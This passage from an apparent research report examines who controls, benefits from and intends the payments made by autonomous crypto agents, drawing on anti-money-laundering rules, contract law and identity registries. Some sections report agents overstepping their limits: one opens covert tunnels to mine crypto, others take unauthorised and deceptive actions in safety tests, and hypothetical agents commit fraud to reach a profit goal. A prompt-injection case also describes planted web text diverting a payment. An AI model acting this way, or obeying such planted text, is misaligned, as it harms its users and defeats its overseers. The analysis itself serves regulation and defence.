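Agents that reproduce could leave a similar trail. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe three ways to arrange their finances. The copies may share one wallet with the developer, or each may keep its own and pay the developer part of any surplus. In both arrangements, an investigator could look for money repeatedly reaching the same person. In the third, each copy keeps everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear earlier, because developers have a reason to build them. If so, profit will be a better clue in the near future than it may be later.

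### An agent that spends everything on computing

Suppose an agent earns 1,000 dollars a month and spends all of it on AI models, servers, tools, transaction fees and repeated attempts at failed tasks. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding once its expected revenue covers these costs. An agent that only breaks even meets this definition but leaves no profit for an owner.

A search for whoever benefits would find only the agent's suppliers. If they charge market prices, calling them its owners would make little sense, just as an electricity company doesn't own the factories it supplies. But an investigator should check the prices, because a deployer could own the computing company and have the agent pay three times the usual rate, so that the profit appears as an expense. Spore.fun's agents did pay for computing on the network of the team that created them, though some of those fees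 may have gone to independent machine owners, and the study does not suggest that the prices were inflated.

The benefit can also bypass the agent's wallet. A creator who holds the agent's token gains when its price rises, even if the agent never sends a payment. Or the agent may build up a reserve that somebody can collect years later. An empty profit account therefore doesn't prove that nobody benefits from the agent. If the suppliers are independent, the creator holds no tokens and nobody can claim the reserve, the benefit test identifies no one, and the only remaining test is who has the power to stop or change the agent.

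### Token holders who profit without influence

Tokens can cause the opposite problem by producing far too many beneficiaries. If 10,000 people each hold a little of an agent's token, a rise in its price benefits them all. The Tax Justice Network would include any human who benefits "in some way", which, read literally, means registering all 10,000. But FATF's test for DeFi arrangements leaves out holders who have no influence.

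FATF's exclusion is the better rule for finding who stands behind an agent. A list of 10,000 small investors would make the two or three people who matter hard to find, and compiling it would intrude on everyone else's privacy. But whether a holder is in fact "without influence" needs checking. Spore.fun's token holders could vote on an agent's offspring, and a holder with most of the votes would have far more influence than one who had bought ten dollars' worth of tokens.

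Someone may also have influence over a service only briefly. FATF warns that attackers may use flash loans (loans taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction) to acquire enough voting tokens to take over a service. A list of holders from the day before or after would not include these attackers. The investigator would need the votes and token balances from the moment of the decision.

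A large or regular share of an agent's surplus should therefore lead to questions about what power the recipient has over the agent, but benefit works less well as a definition of ownership on its own. Someone who takes most of the surplus should probably count as standing behind the agent even if they have given up all power over it. Otherwise, a deployer could throw away the key, keep the income and avoid the duties. People with small shares can be left out unless there is evidence that they act together.

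### Agents that are sold or left behind

Attribution also depends on the date of the transaction, because agents can be sold. If Delta sells an agent that uses an ordinary private key, it may keep a copy of the key, and both Delta and the buyer could then sign transactions. A careful buyer would immediately move the money to a new address. With a sealed key, the parties can instead transfer the power to approve updates. If the buyer forgets to arrange this, Delta may still be able to take the agent's money.

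*ERC-7857*, a proposed Ethereum standard, would represent an agent as a unique token and provide a secure way to transfer the agent's private data, such as its model, memory and character, with the token. A sale could then give investigators a public record of its date and both parties' addresses, but not their names. A private agreement could still leave the profits with the seller.

Death is harder because nobody hands anything over. If Mara dies on Wednesday and her agent has a temporary key that expires on Friday, the agent loses access to her money two days later. If she used Delta's account at an exchange, her heirs can at least write to Delta. But if she set up a sealed agent with no expiry date and told nobody, it could keep trading as long as it could pay for computing. Its profits might keep arriving at an address whose key only she had, and tracing them would lead to the right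 person years after her death, when it was too late.

Two projects explore this situation through speculative design, which uses fictional prototypes to provoke thought. One, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), imagines an Ethereum standard dated 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. It then explores ways to defeat the standard. In one, attackers bribe witnesses to certify that a living owner is dead. In the last, an agent assembles a false human identity, names it as heir and in effect inherits itself. No such standard exists, but the last attack exposes a real weakness in any rule that a name on a form can satisfy.

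*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes an agent that starts work only after its principal has died, using money and memories the principal left to it. Visitors to the project's website can draft a will for such an agent and rehearse it in a simulation, but the researchers have never activated one. If someone did, investigators would know from the start whose wishes the agent followed but could not question that person, so they would have to turn to whoever could end the arrangement or received its money.

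Hu and Fangting point out that an abandoned agent would stop when its money ran out, but any stranger could restart it later by sending funds. The sender might be a new deployer, a fan or somebody who sent money to the wrong address. A single deposit is therefore weak evidence of control, though repeated payments that keep an agent running would be much stronger evidence.

### How often nobody is in control

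No good estimate exists of how many agents have no controller, but the evidence so far suggests that they are rare. Qu and colleagues argue that fully self-sustaining agents are a near-term possibility, but they acknowledge the "current absence" of any and find only limited evidence that today's agents can cover their own costs for long. Even an agent that could would depend on a particular host unless it could start new copies faster than others shut them down. *On the Loose*, a 2026 commentary on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, describes agents that had gone rogue but neither copied their own models nor tried to obtain replacement computers, both of which one would expect of agents trying to survive a shutdown.

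This absence may not last. Qu and colleagues attribute it partly to the difficulty of earning more than an agent costs to run, which becomes less of an obstacle as agents improve and computing gets cheaper. Official figures are little help. In FATF's 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi arrangement in their territory that fell under its standards, but that probably reflects how hard they had looked more than how many exist.

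A useful study would sample active agent wallets, including some found through their transactions rather than only through registries or their creators' announcements. For each wallet, researchers would need to establish who can approve new software, who pays the host, and where any surplus goes. Deployers who say they have no control could let independent engineers examine the code and try to stop the agent, change it, and withdraw a small sum. If the engineers failed, that would be better evidence than the deployer's claim, although the deployer might still have a hidden way to control the agent.

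Researchers could also follow agents after their deployers leave. They would count how many still make payments six months later without new money, repairs or a person renewing the hosting, and how many move to another host after a shutdown. The sample would miss agents whose operators hide well, so it could give only a lower limit on the number of agents without a controller. That would still be better than relying on what deployers say, since they may exaggerate an agent's independence to sell its token or avoid a regulator's questions.

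## Whose intent a delegated transaction carries

An investigator may know who can stop Mara's agent and who collects its profits without knowing whether anybody meant to send 5,000 units to address B. Neither beneficial-ownership rules nor the travel rule records intent. Company registers and customer files record who people are and what they control. Customer checks also cover the purpose of a business relationship, so Mara's exchange may have noted that she opened her account to invest her savings. But that note doesn't describe any particular payment, and a travel-rule message has no field for who or what chose the transfer.

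Courts usually don't need such a record because they infer intent from what people do. FATF expects countries to let courts infer the knowledge and intent behind money laundering from objective facts. When a person orders a payment, those facts include the payee, the amount and the timing. If Mara sent a stranger $9,900 every Monday in a country where banks report payments of $10,000 or more, a court could reasonably conclude that she was avoiding the reports.

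The same pattern on the ledger is much weaker evidence of what Mara was thinking if an agent made those choices. The agent might have sent 9,900 dollars because a lender's fee rises at 10,000, picked Monday because network fees were low, and picked the payee because it came first in a search.

### From the instruction to the signature

In the running example, a chain of decisions might lead to the payment as follows:

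1. Mara asks for a return of at least 6 per cent and wants to be able to withdraw her money at short notice.
2. Delta has already configured the agent to use one stablecoin, to pay at most 5,000 units at a time, and to prefer lenders that pay Delta a referral fee.
3. The AI model decides to look for a lender and consults a second agent, which another company runs.
4. The second agent proposes Quay Lending and supplies address B. The model accepts the proposal and settles on the full 5,000 units.
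5. The wallet service signs, because the payment is within its limits.

People made general decisions in the first two steps, and software made all the specific choices. Neither Mara nor anyone at Delta had heard of Quay.

Employers delegate in much the same way. A shop owner who gives a buyer a budget has not chosen the stock. But if the stock turns out to be stolen, a court can question the buyer about what he knew, and he can go to prison. Delta's agent cannot give evidence in that sense. Anyone can ask the model why it chose Quay, but its answer would be new output and might not describe what produced that choice.

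### Who intended what when the payment goes wrong

In one version of the story, Mara tells the agent to put 5,000 units aside for a tax bill, but it misreads the task and lends them to Quay for a year. No person intended that loan. Mara intended to keep the money available, Delta intended its agent to follow her instructions, and Quay intended to accept a deposit from a willing customer.

In another case, an attacker deceives the agent by planting hidden text on a web page, telling AI agents that Quay has moved to a new address, B, which the attacker owns. The attacker intended the payment to B, whereas Mara and Delta intended at most to pay an honest lender. An attacker has already tricked one real agent, AIxbt, into sending ether. The attacker's intent is the easiest to describe but perhaps the hardest to prove, because the attacker can delete the hidden text afterwards. The best surviving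 evidence may be Delta's copy of what the agent read.

The agent may also break the law to reach its goal. In this case, address B is a wallet that the agent opened. The agent trades a token back and forth between A and B to make it look popular, then sells it to the people this attracts. Mara and Delta both intended to make a profit, but neither intended fraud. Marino and Juels imagine a similar case in which an agent launches a pyramid scheme after its operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit.

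Some evidence suggests that agents use forbidden means without being told to. Marino and Juels report that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their agents opening covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found agents taking unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. An unlawful payment therefore does not necessarily result from an unlawful instruction, though neither finding shows how often ordinary payment agents behave this way.

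### Lobstar Wilde's gift

The best-known real case is closest to the misread task. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, the trading agent behind the oversized tip, gave a stranger its entire holding of a meme token. Its creator, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set it the goal of turning 50,000 dollars into 1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The stranger had asked on X for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent tokens worth about 441,000 dollars. (Marino and Juels put the intended tip at 100 dollars and the transfer at 450,000.)

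Accounts of the cause differ. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes it to a crash that wiped the agent's knowledge of its balance but left its wallet files intact, after which the agent mistook its whole holding for tokens it had just bought. The crash explanation is more specific and, if it is right, the agent may have understood the request and been wrong only about what it owned.

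On either account, Pash wanted the agent to make money, the stranger asked for a small gift, and no person chose the amount. None of this can be seen in the blockchain entry, which would be the same if the owner had meant to give that amount and signed the transfer personally. A court would need the agent's session logs to tell an accident from a deliberate gift.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

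Contract law dealt with part of this problem long before AI agents could make payments. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which calls a program that acts without human review an electronic agent. Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces, provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms that resulted. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract. Mara therefore can't escape a contract with Quay just because she never saw it. The Ohio provision leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law and does not decide whether Mara or Delta is the party to it.

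The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in 2024 with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

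Under the guide, courts should identify that person by looking for whoever has the strongest link to the action. It suggests several factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If Delta invests pooled savings in its own name, that person is probably Delta. If Mara uses Delta's service to deal with Quay directly, it is probably Mara. Agreeing on the answer in advance would avoid the dispute. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for businesses that contract this way (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the European Law Institute has not adopted them.

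The Model Law separates attribution from state of mind. Its drafters considered a rule for determining what a person intends or knows when a system acts without review. One suggestion was to look at how the person designed the system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. The drafters left the question to judges because legal requirements and circumstances vary widely.

Article 8, which is optional, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the person behind it could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it. The guide applies this rule to programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce something unexpected.

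This gives sensible results in Mara's case. If the agent misread her instruction about the tax money, Quay had no reason to suspect a mistake and could probably hold her to the loan. The attacker who planted the false address, however, knew that nobody on Mara's side expected to pay it, so any contract the attacker claimed would fail. The agent's fraud gets no special treatment, because under article 10 a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking the law just because it used an automated system.

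Lobstar Wilde's transfer fits less easily because it looks like a gift, and the Model Law covers only contracts. A stranger who asks for 4 SOL and receives something worth far more has good reason to suspect an error, but the law of mistaken payments, not article 8, would decide whether he could keep it. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) describes a partial precedent from Canada, in which a company called Copytrack meant to send an investor its own tokens and sent more valuable ether by mistake. A British Columbia court let Copytrack trace and recover the ether, worth about 400,000 Canadian dollars, even though it had since passed to third parties.

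### What the programmer knew in *Quoine v B2C2*

The leading judgment on knowledge and automated trading comes from that same Singapore court. A firm called B2C2 traded on Quoine's crypto exchange using software that a Mr Boonen had programmed. When the exchange had too few other orders for a reliable price, the software offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price.

Quoine had failed to update some login details, so its own trading program stopped supplying orders. On 19 April 2017, its system treated two customers who had traded with borrowed money as unable to cover their debts, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the seven trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

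Quoine relied on the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was wrong about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted.

At trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared trading software to a kitchen blender, a machine that does only what people have set it up to do. The judge therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended when he wrote the program. The Court of Appeal agreed and refined the test, asking whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit that. It found that he had not, and that he had chosen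 the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority added that the two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades, which was another reason Quoine lost.

Jonathan Mance dissented and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought it wrong to ignore the circumstances of the actual trades just because computers had made them, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have thought on learning what was going on. B2C2's email to Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" left little doubt about the answer.

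### Why the test strains for an AI model

The majority's reasoning works because someone wrote the rule that produced the price. A court could trace the price back to that rule and ask Boonen why he included it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the law of mistake in Singapore, describes deterministic programs like his as applying pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions.

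The developer trained the model behind Delta's agent on large amounts of data, Delta added settings, and Mara wrote an instruction in plain English, but nobody wrote code to make the agent send 5,000 units to B. All three have some claim to be the programmer, though none could have predicted the result. *AI Identity* points out that a model may answer the same request differently at different times, so confirming an agent's identity does not make its behaviour predictable.

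The word "deterministic" is slightly misleading here, because how much of the choice a person could foresee matters more than whether the program is random. Delta could remove most of the randomness from the model's output and still not know in advance how the model would answer Mara's request. A program that picks at random from three approved lenders is not deterministic, but its programmer knows every choice it could make. The trial judge in *Quoine* left this issue open and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

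Parts of the test should still apply to AI agents. The Court of Appeal asked only whether the programmers had a type of mistake in mind, not whether they had predicted the exact one. It also counted anything that the person running the program learned before the contract was formed. Delta knows that agents in general misread instructions and follow planted text. If it discovered that its own agents kept profiting from other people's errors and left them running, a court could hold that knowledge against it without examining the model.

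Mance's approach would adapt more easily, since it does not depend on foresight. But it helps only with payments that look wrong to anyone who sees them, such as Lobstar Wilde's gift. The loan of Mara's tax money would look like an ordinary deposit.

### Influence that the user cannot see

Courts that look for the intent behind Mara's payment may also find Delta's interests. Delta told its agent to prefer lenders that pay referral fees, and Mara doesn't know this. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that the companies that design, build and market agents are "shadow principals" because they have lasting and extensive influence over what an agent does, even while it appears to act only for its user. Lee also argues that agency law, which governs people who act for others, can't adequately deal with this influence and should be adapted rather than abandoned.

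Genasci Smith and her co-authors give the example of Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, launched in 2025, which buys goods from other companies' websites on a shopper's behalf. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. The law treats software as its user's instrument, so a court may attribute a purchase entirely to the shopper even if Amazon's interests shaped it.

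However, a company can influence a payment without intending that particular payment. A developer that trains a model to be cautious affects every payment its users' agents make, but it has no view about Quay. Delta, by contrast, meant its referral setting to steer customers towards a class of lenders, and it profits when this succeeds. If Quay belongs to that class, Delta's intent is arguably closer to the payment than Mara's.

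Genasci Smith and colleagues want legislation that would require developers and deployers in high-stakes fields to act loyally towards users, disclose such fees and, for certain actions in areas such as finance, get the user's consent first. A consent screen naming Quay and the amount would restore most of the evidence a court gets from an ordinary payment order. It would also make agents much less convenient to use, and people who see ten such screens a day may stop reading them.

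### Contracts, strict liability and crimes that require knowledge

How much the missing intent matters depends on the kind of law. Contract law mostly relies on how a person's conduct appears to others, so it can bind people to terms they never saw. Strict liability applies whatever the person knew. The US Treasury, for example, can impose a civil penalty for a payment to a sanctioned person without proving that the payer knew who the recipient was. But to convict somebody of money laundering, prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant knew or at least suspected that the money came from crime.

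| What went wrong | Contract | Strict liability | Crime that requires knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the task | Probably binding, unless the recipient knew or should have known of the mistake | Possible, for example if the recipient is under sanctions | Probably nobody is guilty |
| Planted text deceived the agent | The attacker cannot rely on it | Possible for Mara or Delta, though they are victims too | The attacker |
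| The agent broke the law to reach its goal | A court may refuse to enforce it | Possible for whoever the law treats as the payer | Mara or Delta, but only if they knew or looked away |

Beneficial-ownership and travel-rule records are most useful for the strict-liability column, where names are enough. For the last column, prosecutors can use them only to identify whose devices and messages to search.

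The most serious gap is in the bottom right-hand cell. If the agent invented the fraud and nobody noticed, there may be victims but no guilty person. The doctrine of wilful blindness narrows this gap a little. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge in contract cases, and criminal courts in many countries reason similarly. A court may therefore treat a deployer who sees impossible profits month after month and asks no questions as having known of the fraud. Legislators could narrow the gap further by punishing careless supervision, which would not require prosecutors to prove that anyone knew about the payment.

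### What mandates, delegation records and logs prove

Engineers have tried to supply the missing evidence of intent in advance. Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, designed a system in which the user signs a mandate before the agent spends anything. One example mandate lets an agent buy up to three units of an item from a named seller, at no more than 100 dollars each, before a certain date. A smart contract holds the money, checks the user's signature and rejects any payment outside the mandate's limits. It also records on the blockchain which mandate each allowed payment falls under.

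Such a mandate proves that someone with Mara's key approved certain limits before the payment, and that the payment was within them. Mara could still say that somebody had stolen her key or that she had not understood what she signed, so Acharya goes too far in claiming that neither the user nor the agent could later deny having authorised a transaction.

A narrower mandate is better evidence of intent. If Mara's mandate names Quay's true address, the planted text fails because the mandate allows no other address. If it permits "any lender", both the misread loan and the diverted payment fall within it. Acharya accepts that an agent can still behave badly within its permitted scope. A mandate that fixes the payee, amount and date would be nearly perfect evidence of intent, but Mara would then have made the decision herself and would have little need for an agent.

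A delegation record covers a longer period. It might state that an agent may spend up to a daily limit from one account, for one purpose, until the user revokes the permission. This shows whose authority the agent was using, much as identity binding links an agent to a person. When one agent passes work to another, each step should narrow the permission. *AI Identity* found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. It also cites a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. The others used shared passwords for programs or credentials borrowed from employees, so their records may not show which agent acted.

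*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes time-limited delegations that would make it harder for owners to disown their agents. It gives mathematical proofs, under stated security assumptions, that the system enforces those limits. Acharya's evaluation is a reasoned analysis of possible attacks. Neither is a trial with real users and hostile web pages, which would be needed to measure how often a payment complies with the mandate but isn't what the person who signed it intended.

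Of these records, only the execution log could explain the choice of address B. A full log would contain Mara's words, Delta's settings, the second agent's proposal, the pages the model read and its output. It could reveal the planted text or show that the agent had lost track of its balance. But Delta keeps the log and may have reasons to edit or lose it. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed requiring parties to disclose information such as operation logs, but left that to other laws.

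## Whether agents must pass anyone who has to ask who they are

An investigator can ask Delta for its agent's log only after finding Delta. Beneficial-ownership rules and the travel rule help identify Delta if the money passes through an obliged entity, a business legally required to check its customers' identities, but Mara's agent can pay people on a public blockchain without using one.

### Three routes for Mara's money

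Suppose Mara buys 5,000 units of a stablecoin at a European exchange. On the first route, the agent pays Quay Lending directly from her exchange account to Quay's account at another exchange. On the second, Mara moves the units to a self-hosted wallet, and the agent sends them to address B, another self-hosted wallet. On the third, the agent moves them from her wallet into a DeFi lending pool, where smart contracts lend depositors' money to strangers.

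| Point on the route | Through exchanges | From wallet to wallet | Through a DeFi pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara buys the units | Her exchange must identify her | Her exchange must identify her | Her exchange must identify her |
| The units leave her exchange | Her exchange must send her name and Quay's to Quay's exchange | Her exchange must record whose wallet it is and, above 1,000 euros, assess whether it is hers | The same as from wallet to wallet |
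| The agent pays | This is the same transfer | Nobody has to identify anyone | Whoever controls the pool must identify Mara, if anyone controls it |
| The units move on | Quay's exchange must already have identified Quay | Nobody has to identify anyone until the units reach an obliged entity | Whoever controls the pool must identify the borrower |
| Somebody sells them for ordinary money | Quay's exchange knows the seller | The buyer must identify the seller, if it is an obliged entity | The buyer must identify the seller, if it is an obliged entity |

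On the first route, both parties are on file and a message links them. On the second, there may be an obliged entity at each end, but none handles the payment itself. Mara's exchange knows that she moved money to a wallet, and another exchange may later identify whoever sells the units, but neither has a duty to link her to the seller.

FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) notes that nobody has to report a transfer between two self-hosted wallets as suspicious, although sanctions rules may still apply to the people making it. An exchange can monitor the wallets its own customers pay, but it has little view of wallets several transfers further on.

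The third route adds a difficulty, because a pool mixes deposits. When a stranger borrows from it, the ledger cannot show whether the loan came from Mara's units or somebody else's.

Some transfers never reach a blockchain. If Mara and Quay used the same exchange, it could make the transfer by changing two balances in its own books. This helps an investigator if the exchange is licensed, because one firm then holds both names. An unlicensed exchange might have no names, and the public ledger would not show the transfer.

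### What governments know about the gap

Most jurisdictions that have rated the risk of direct transfers between self-hosted wallets consider it high, but few say they collect data on these transfers. In the FATF (2026) survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated the risk as high, five as medium and three as low. Only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess market data on the transfers. At least 27 jurisdictions therefore rated the risk as high without saying they collect and assess such data.

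FATF has tried to estimate the size of this market, but the figures it got from different companies varied too much to publish. The high ratings therefore mostly reflect what could go wrong rather than how often it does. A commonly cited estimate from the analysis firm Chainalysis is that stablecoins made up 84 per cent of the 154 billion dollars in illicit crypto-asset transactions in 2025, but it doesn't show how much of that money went directly from wallet to wallet, or what share of all such transfers was criminal.

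The figures for DeFi suggest that the duties in the table's last column are seldom put into practice. Of 142 jurisdictions, 44 said their anti-money-laundering measures apply to DeFi arrangements. Only 26 had assessed the risks, so at least 18 had measures but no finished assessment. Four required DeFi arrangements to get a licence or register, two had licensed or registered any, and one had taken enforcement action.

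By comparison, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had a travel rule for crypto businesses. FATF attributes the difference partly to DeFi services that cross borders and have no legal form, and partly to supervisors who lack the staff and expertise to work out who is in control.

### Accounts and agents that anyone can create

Anyone can use a public blockchain without permission. Creating an address is free, and no one else has to know it exists until it appears in a transaction. Setting up an agent costs little more, because free software and downloadable models are widely available, though running a capable model costs money.

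This makes it hard to exclude anyone by blocking a particular address or agent. If a service refuses payments from address A, Mara's agent can create a new address in a moment, without the identity check she would have to pass to replace a closed bank account. FATF observes that criminals generate new addresses and abandon old ones, which makes it harder for authorities to tell whether a transfer is connected with a crime.

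*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public registry to give agents lasting identities. The registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and, according to Jin and colleagues, held 386,665 entries on 26 blockchain networks by early August. Researchers found that most entries in the registry were empty or copies of a template.

Registering an agent takes a few steps:

1. Someone uses a blockchain address to call the registry's smart contract and pays the network fee.
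2. The contract gives the agent a number and issues a unique token to an address. Whoever holds the token owns the entry.
3. The owner links the token to a file that gives the agent's name, a description, a picture and ways to contact it. This can happen later, and many owners never do it.
4. The entry can also name a payment address for the agent. This starts as the owner's own address, and changing it requires a signature from the new one.

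A registry entry proves that somebody with a blockchain address owns the entry and chose the file it links to. If the entry lists a separate payment address, it also proves that whoever controlled that address agreed to the connection. An investigator who starts with an address might find it in the registry and learn which agent it supposedly belongs to.

However, the entry doesn't have to name a person. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the specification, has no required field for the owner's legal name, and the agent's name can be anything. Owners can optionally link to an outside identity record. The specification also warns that registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. Nothing in the specification proves that an AI agent is behind the entry.

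The registry also lets clients rate agents, but a stranger learns little from a rating left by a fake client. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which studied three networks until mid-May 2026, estimated that fabricating or destroying an agent's reputation typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. Depending on the network, 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts.

Ownership was also concentrated. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of owning addresses held 58.5 per cent of the entries, and 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 entries, nearly half the total there. This could help an investigator, because identifying one large owner would connect thousands of entries to that person or firm. But some large owners are platforms that register agents for other people, and owners can sell their tokens.

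An agent that only buys services doesn't need an entry in the registry. The first draft required every participant to register, but the later draft dropped the requirement for these clients. Mara's agent could therefore make payments for years without appearing in the registry.

### Issuers that can freeze a stablecoin

A stablecoin's issuer can see every transfer of its token on the ledger, including those between self-hosted wallets. It can often program the token's smart contract to refuse transfers to or from listed addresses, or to destroy the tokens those addresses hold.

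Issuers generally identify only their direct customers, mostly exchanges and large institutions, who buy tokens from them or redeem tokens for ordinary money. Mara bought her tokens from an exchange, so the issuer has probably never identified her, and it need not identify anyone who later receives them in a self-hosted wallet. The tokens could pass through fifty such wallets before a holder asked the issuer to redeem them.

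A freeze may still lead to a name, because an honest owner has a reason to ask the issuer for the tokens back, while a thief would probably abandon them. If an agent used the wallet to pay for computing, freezing it could also bring the deployer forward to keep the agent running. An issuer that examines a wallet at the request of police may also report it as suspicious where the law allows, which partly makes up for the lack of an exchange.

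In its summary of the stablecoin report, FATF also lists a stronger control, allow-listing, as good practice where appropriate. With allow-listing, an issuer lets only approved addresses hold or move its token. If approval required an identity check, Mara or Delta would have to pass one before the agent could use the stablecoin. This would close the gap on the second route for that token, but it would also end open participation and create the kind of identity files that critics fear.

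People who expect a freeze can switch to a token that nobody can freeze. FATF says freezes in 2025 may encourage sanctioned Iranian entities to use DAI, a stablecoin without a freeze function. It also describes a Cambodia-based financial group that had laundered at least $4 billion. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing.

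Moving tokens to another blockchain can also weaken the issuer's control. A service may hold the original tokens on one blockchain and issue substitutes, called wrapped tokens, on another. The original issuer may be unable to freeze a particular person's wrapped tokens. It could still freeze the service's reserve of original tokens, but that would hurt everyone who relied on the reserve.

### Following the money to a name

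Before an issuer can freeze stolen tokens, someone has to find the address that holds them. Investigators do much of this tracing by hand, but AI agents can now do part of it. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent could trace money in 24 real cases from 2018 to 2025, using records of 5.05 million Ethereum transfers.

The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In each case, it started with a few known transfers and had up to 50 rounds of queries, in which it could look up the history of any address it came across. It then submitted a list of the transfers it classified as part of the case, and the researchers compared the list with labels from earlier investigations.

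On average, 80.8 per cent of the transfers it listed were labelled as part of the case, and its list included 59.7 per cent of all the labelled transfers. In 23 of the 24 cases, it also found relevant addresses that were not in the starting clues. This is useful work for a machine to do in one attempt, but there were two kinds of failure that the averages don't show.

The first was incomplete tracing in the largest cases. The largest by number of records was the theft of nearly 1.46 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. FATF attributes it to North Korean hackers who moved the money through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. The case had 199,518 transfers, and the agent submitted 2,085, of which 94 per cent were correct. It found less than 2 per cent of the transfers in each of the three largest cases. The 50-round limit was probably much of the reason, because the agent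 had seen only about 2 per cent of the relevant Bybit transfers when it stopped. The result doesn't show how much it could find with more rounds.

In a case involving the exchange Bitpoint, the agent made the opposite mistake and included too much. It found 94 per cent of the labelled transfers, but they made up less than 8 per cent of its list. The earlier investigators may have missed some relevant transfers, but probably not enough to explain that result. Freezing every address on such a list would probably freeze the money of many uninvolved people.

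Even a perfect list would contain addresses but no names, so investigators would still need customer files or other evidence. FATF describes a Canadian case in which suspected drug traffickers bought ether at a regulated exchange, swapped it for stablecoins on services that did not check identities, and moved the stablecoins to wallets controlled by a shell company. They then sold them through regulated exchanges and private brokers. Canada's financial intelligence unit helped the police trace the proceeds and identify the network. Regulated firms had handled transactions at the start and end of the chain, and beneficial-ownership records could in principle have helped identify who controlled the shell company.

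### Checks at the point of cashing out

A thief will usually have to convert stolen crypto-assets into ordinary money at some point to pay for things like rent. *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring crypto-assets from 0 to 100 based on their public transaction history, with 100 for the cleanest. Exchanges, issuers and banks would refuse to convert anything that scored below a minimum set by the authorities. Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, but they wrote the paper in their own names.

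The proposal gives no formula, but the simplest score would be the percentage of clean money in a wallet. Suppose address B holds 5,000 units that a fraudster stole from Mara and 15,000 units with an innocent history. Its score would be 75. An exchange with a minimum of 80 would refuse to convert the units, while one with a minimum of 70 would accept them.

Such a score works better for bitcoin than for stablecoins. A bitcoin wallet holds separate amounts, each with a history that anyone can trace to its creation. Stablecoin units that enter the same wallet become indistinguishable, so the score has to describe the wallet as a whole.

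Aldasoro and colleagues describe a range of possible rules. The most lenient uses a deny list and rejects coins that have passed through an address known to be linked to crime. The strictest uses an allow list and accepts coins only if they have passed through addresses whose holders have completed an identity check. Intermediate rules could set different conversion limits for different scores, or require coins to have been at approved addresses for a certain time.

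Under the strict rule, everyone who used a self-hosted wallet, including anyone who deployed an agent, would have to identify themselves for their coins to be convertible. The lenient rule would not identify anyone new, because exchanges already have to identify the person cashing out. But it would give honest people a reason to check coins before accepting them. Aldasoro and colleagues call this a duty of care and think it could spread to people who deal only through self-hosted wallets. Agents could check every payment, so a deployer would have less excuse for accepting coins with a bad history than someone who handles payments themselves.

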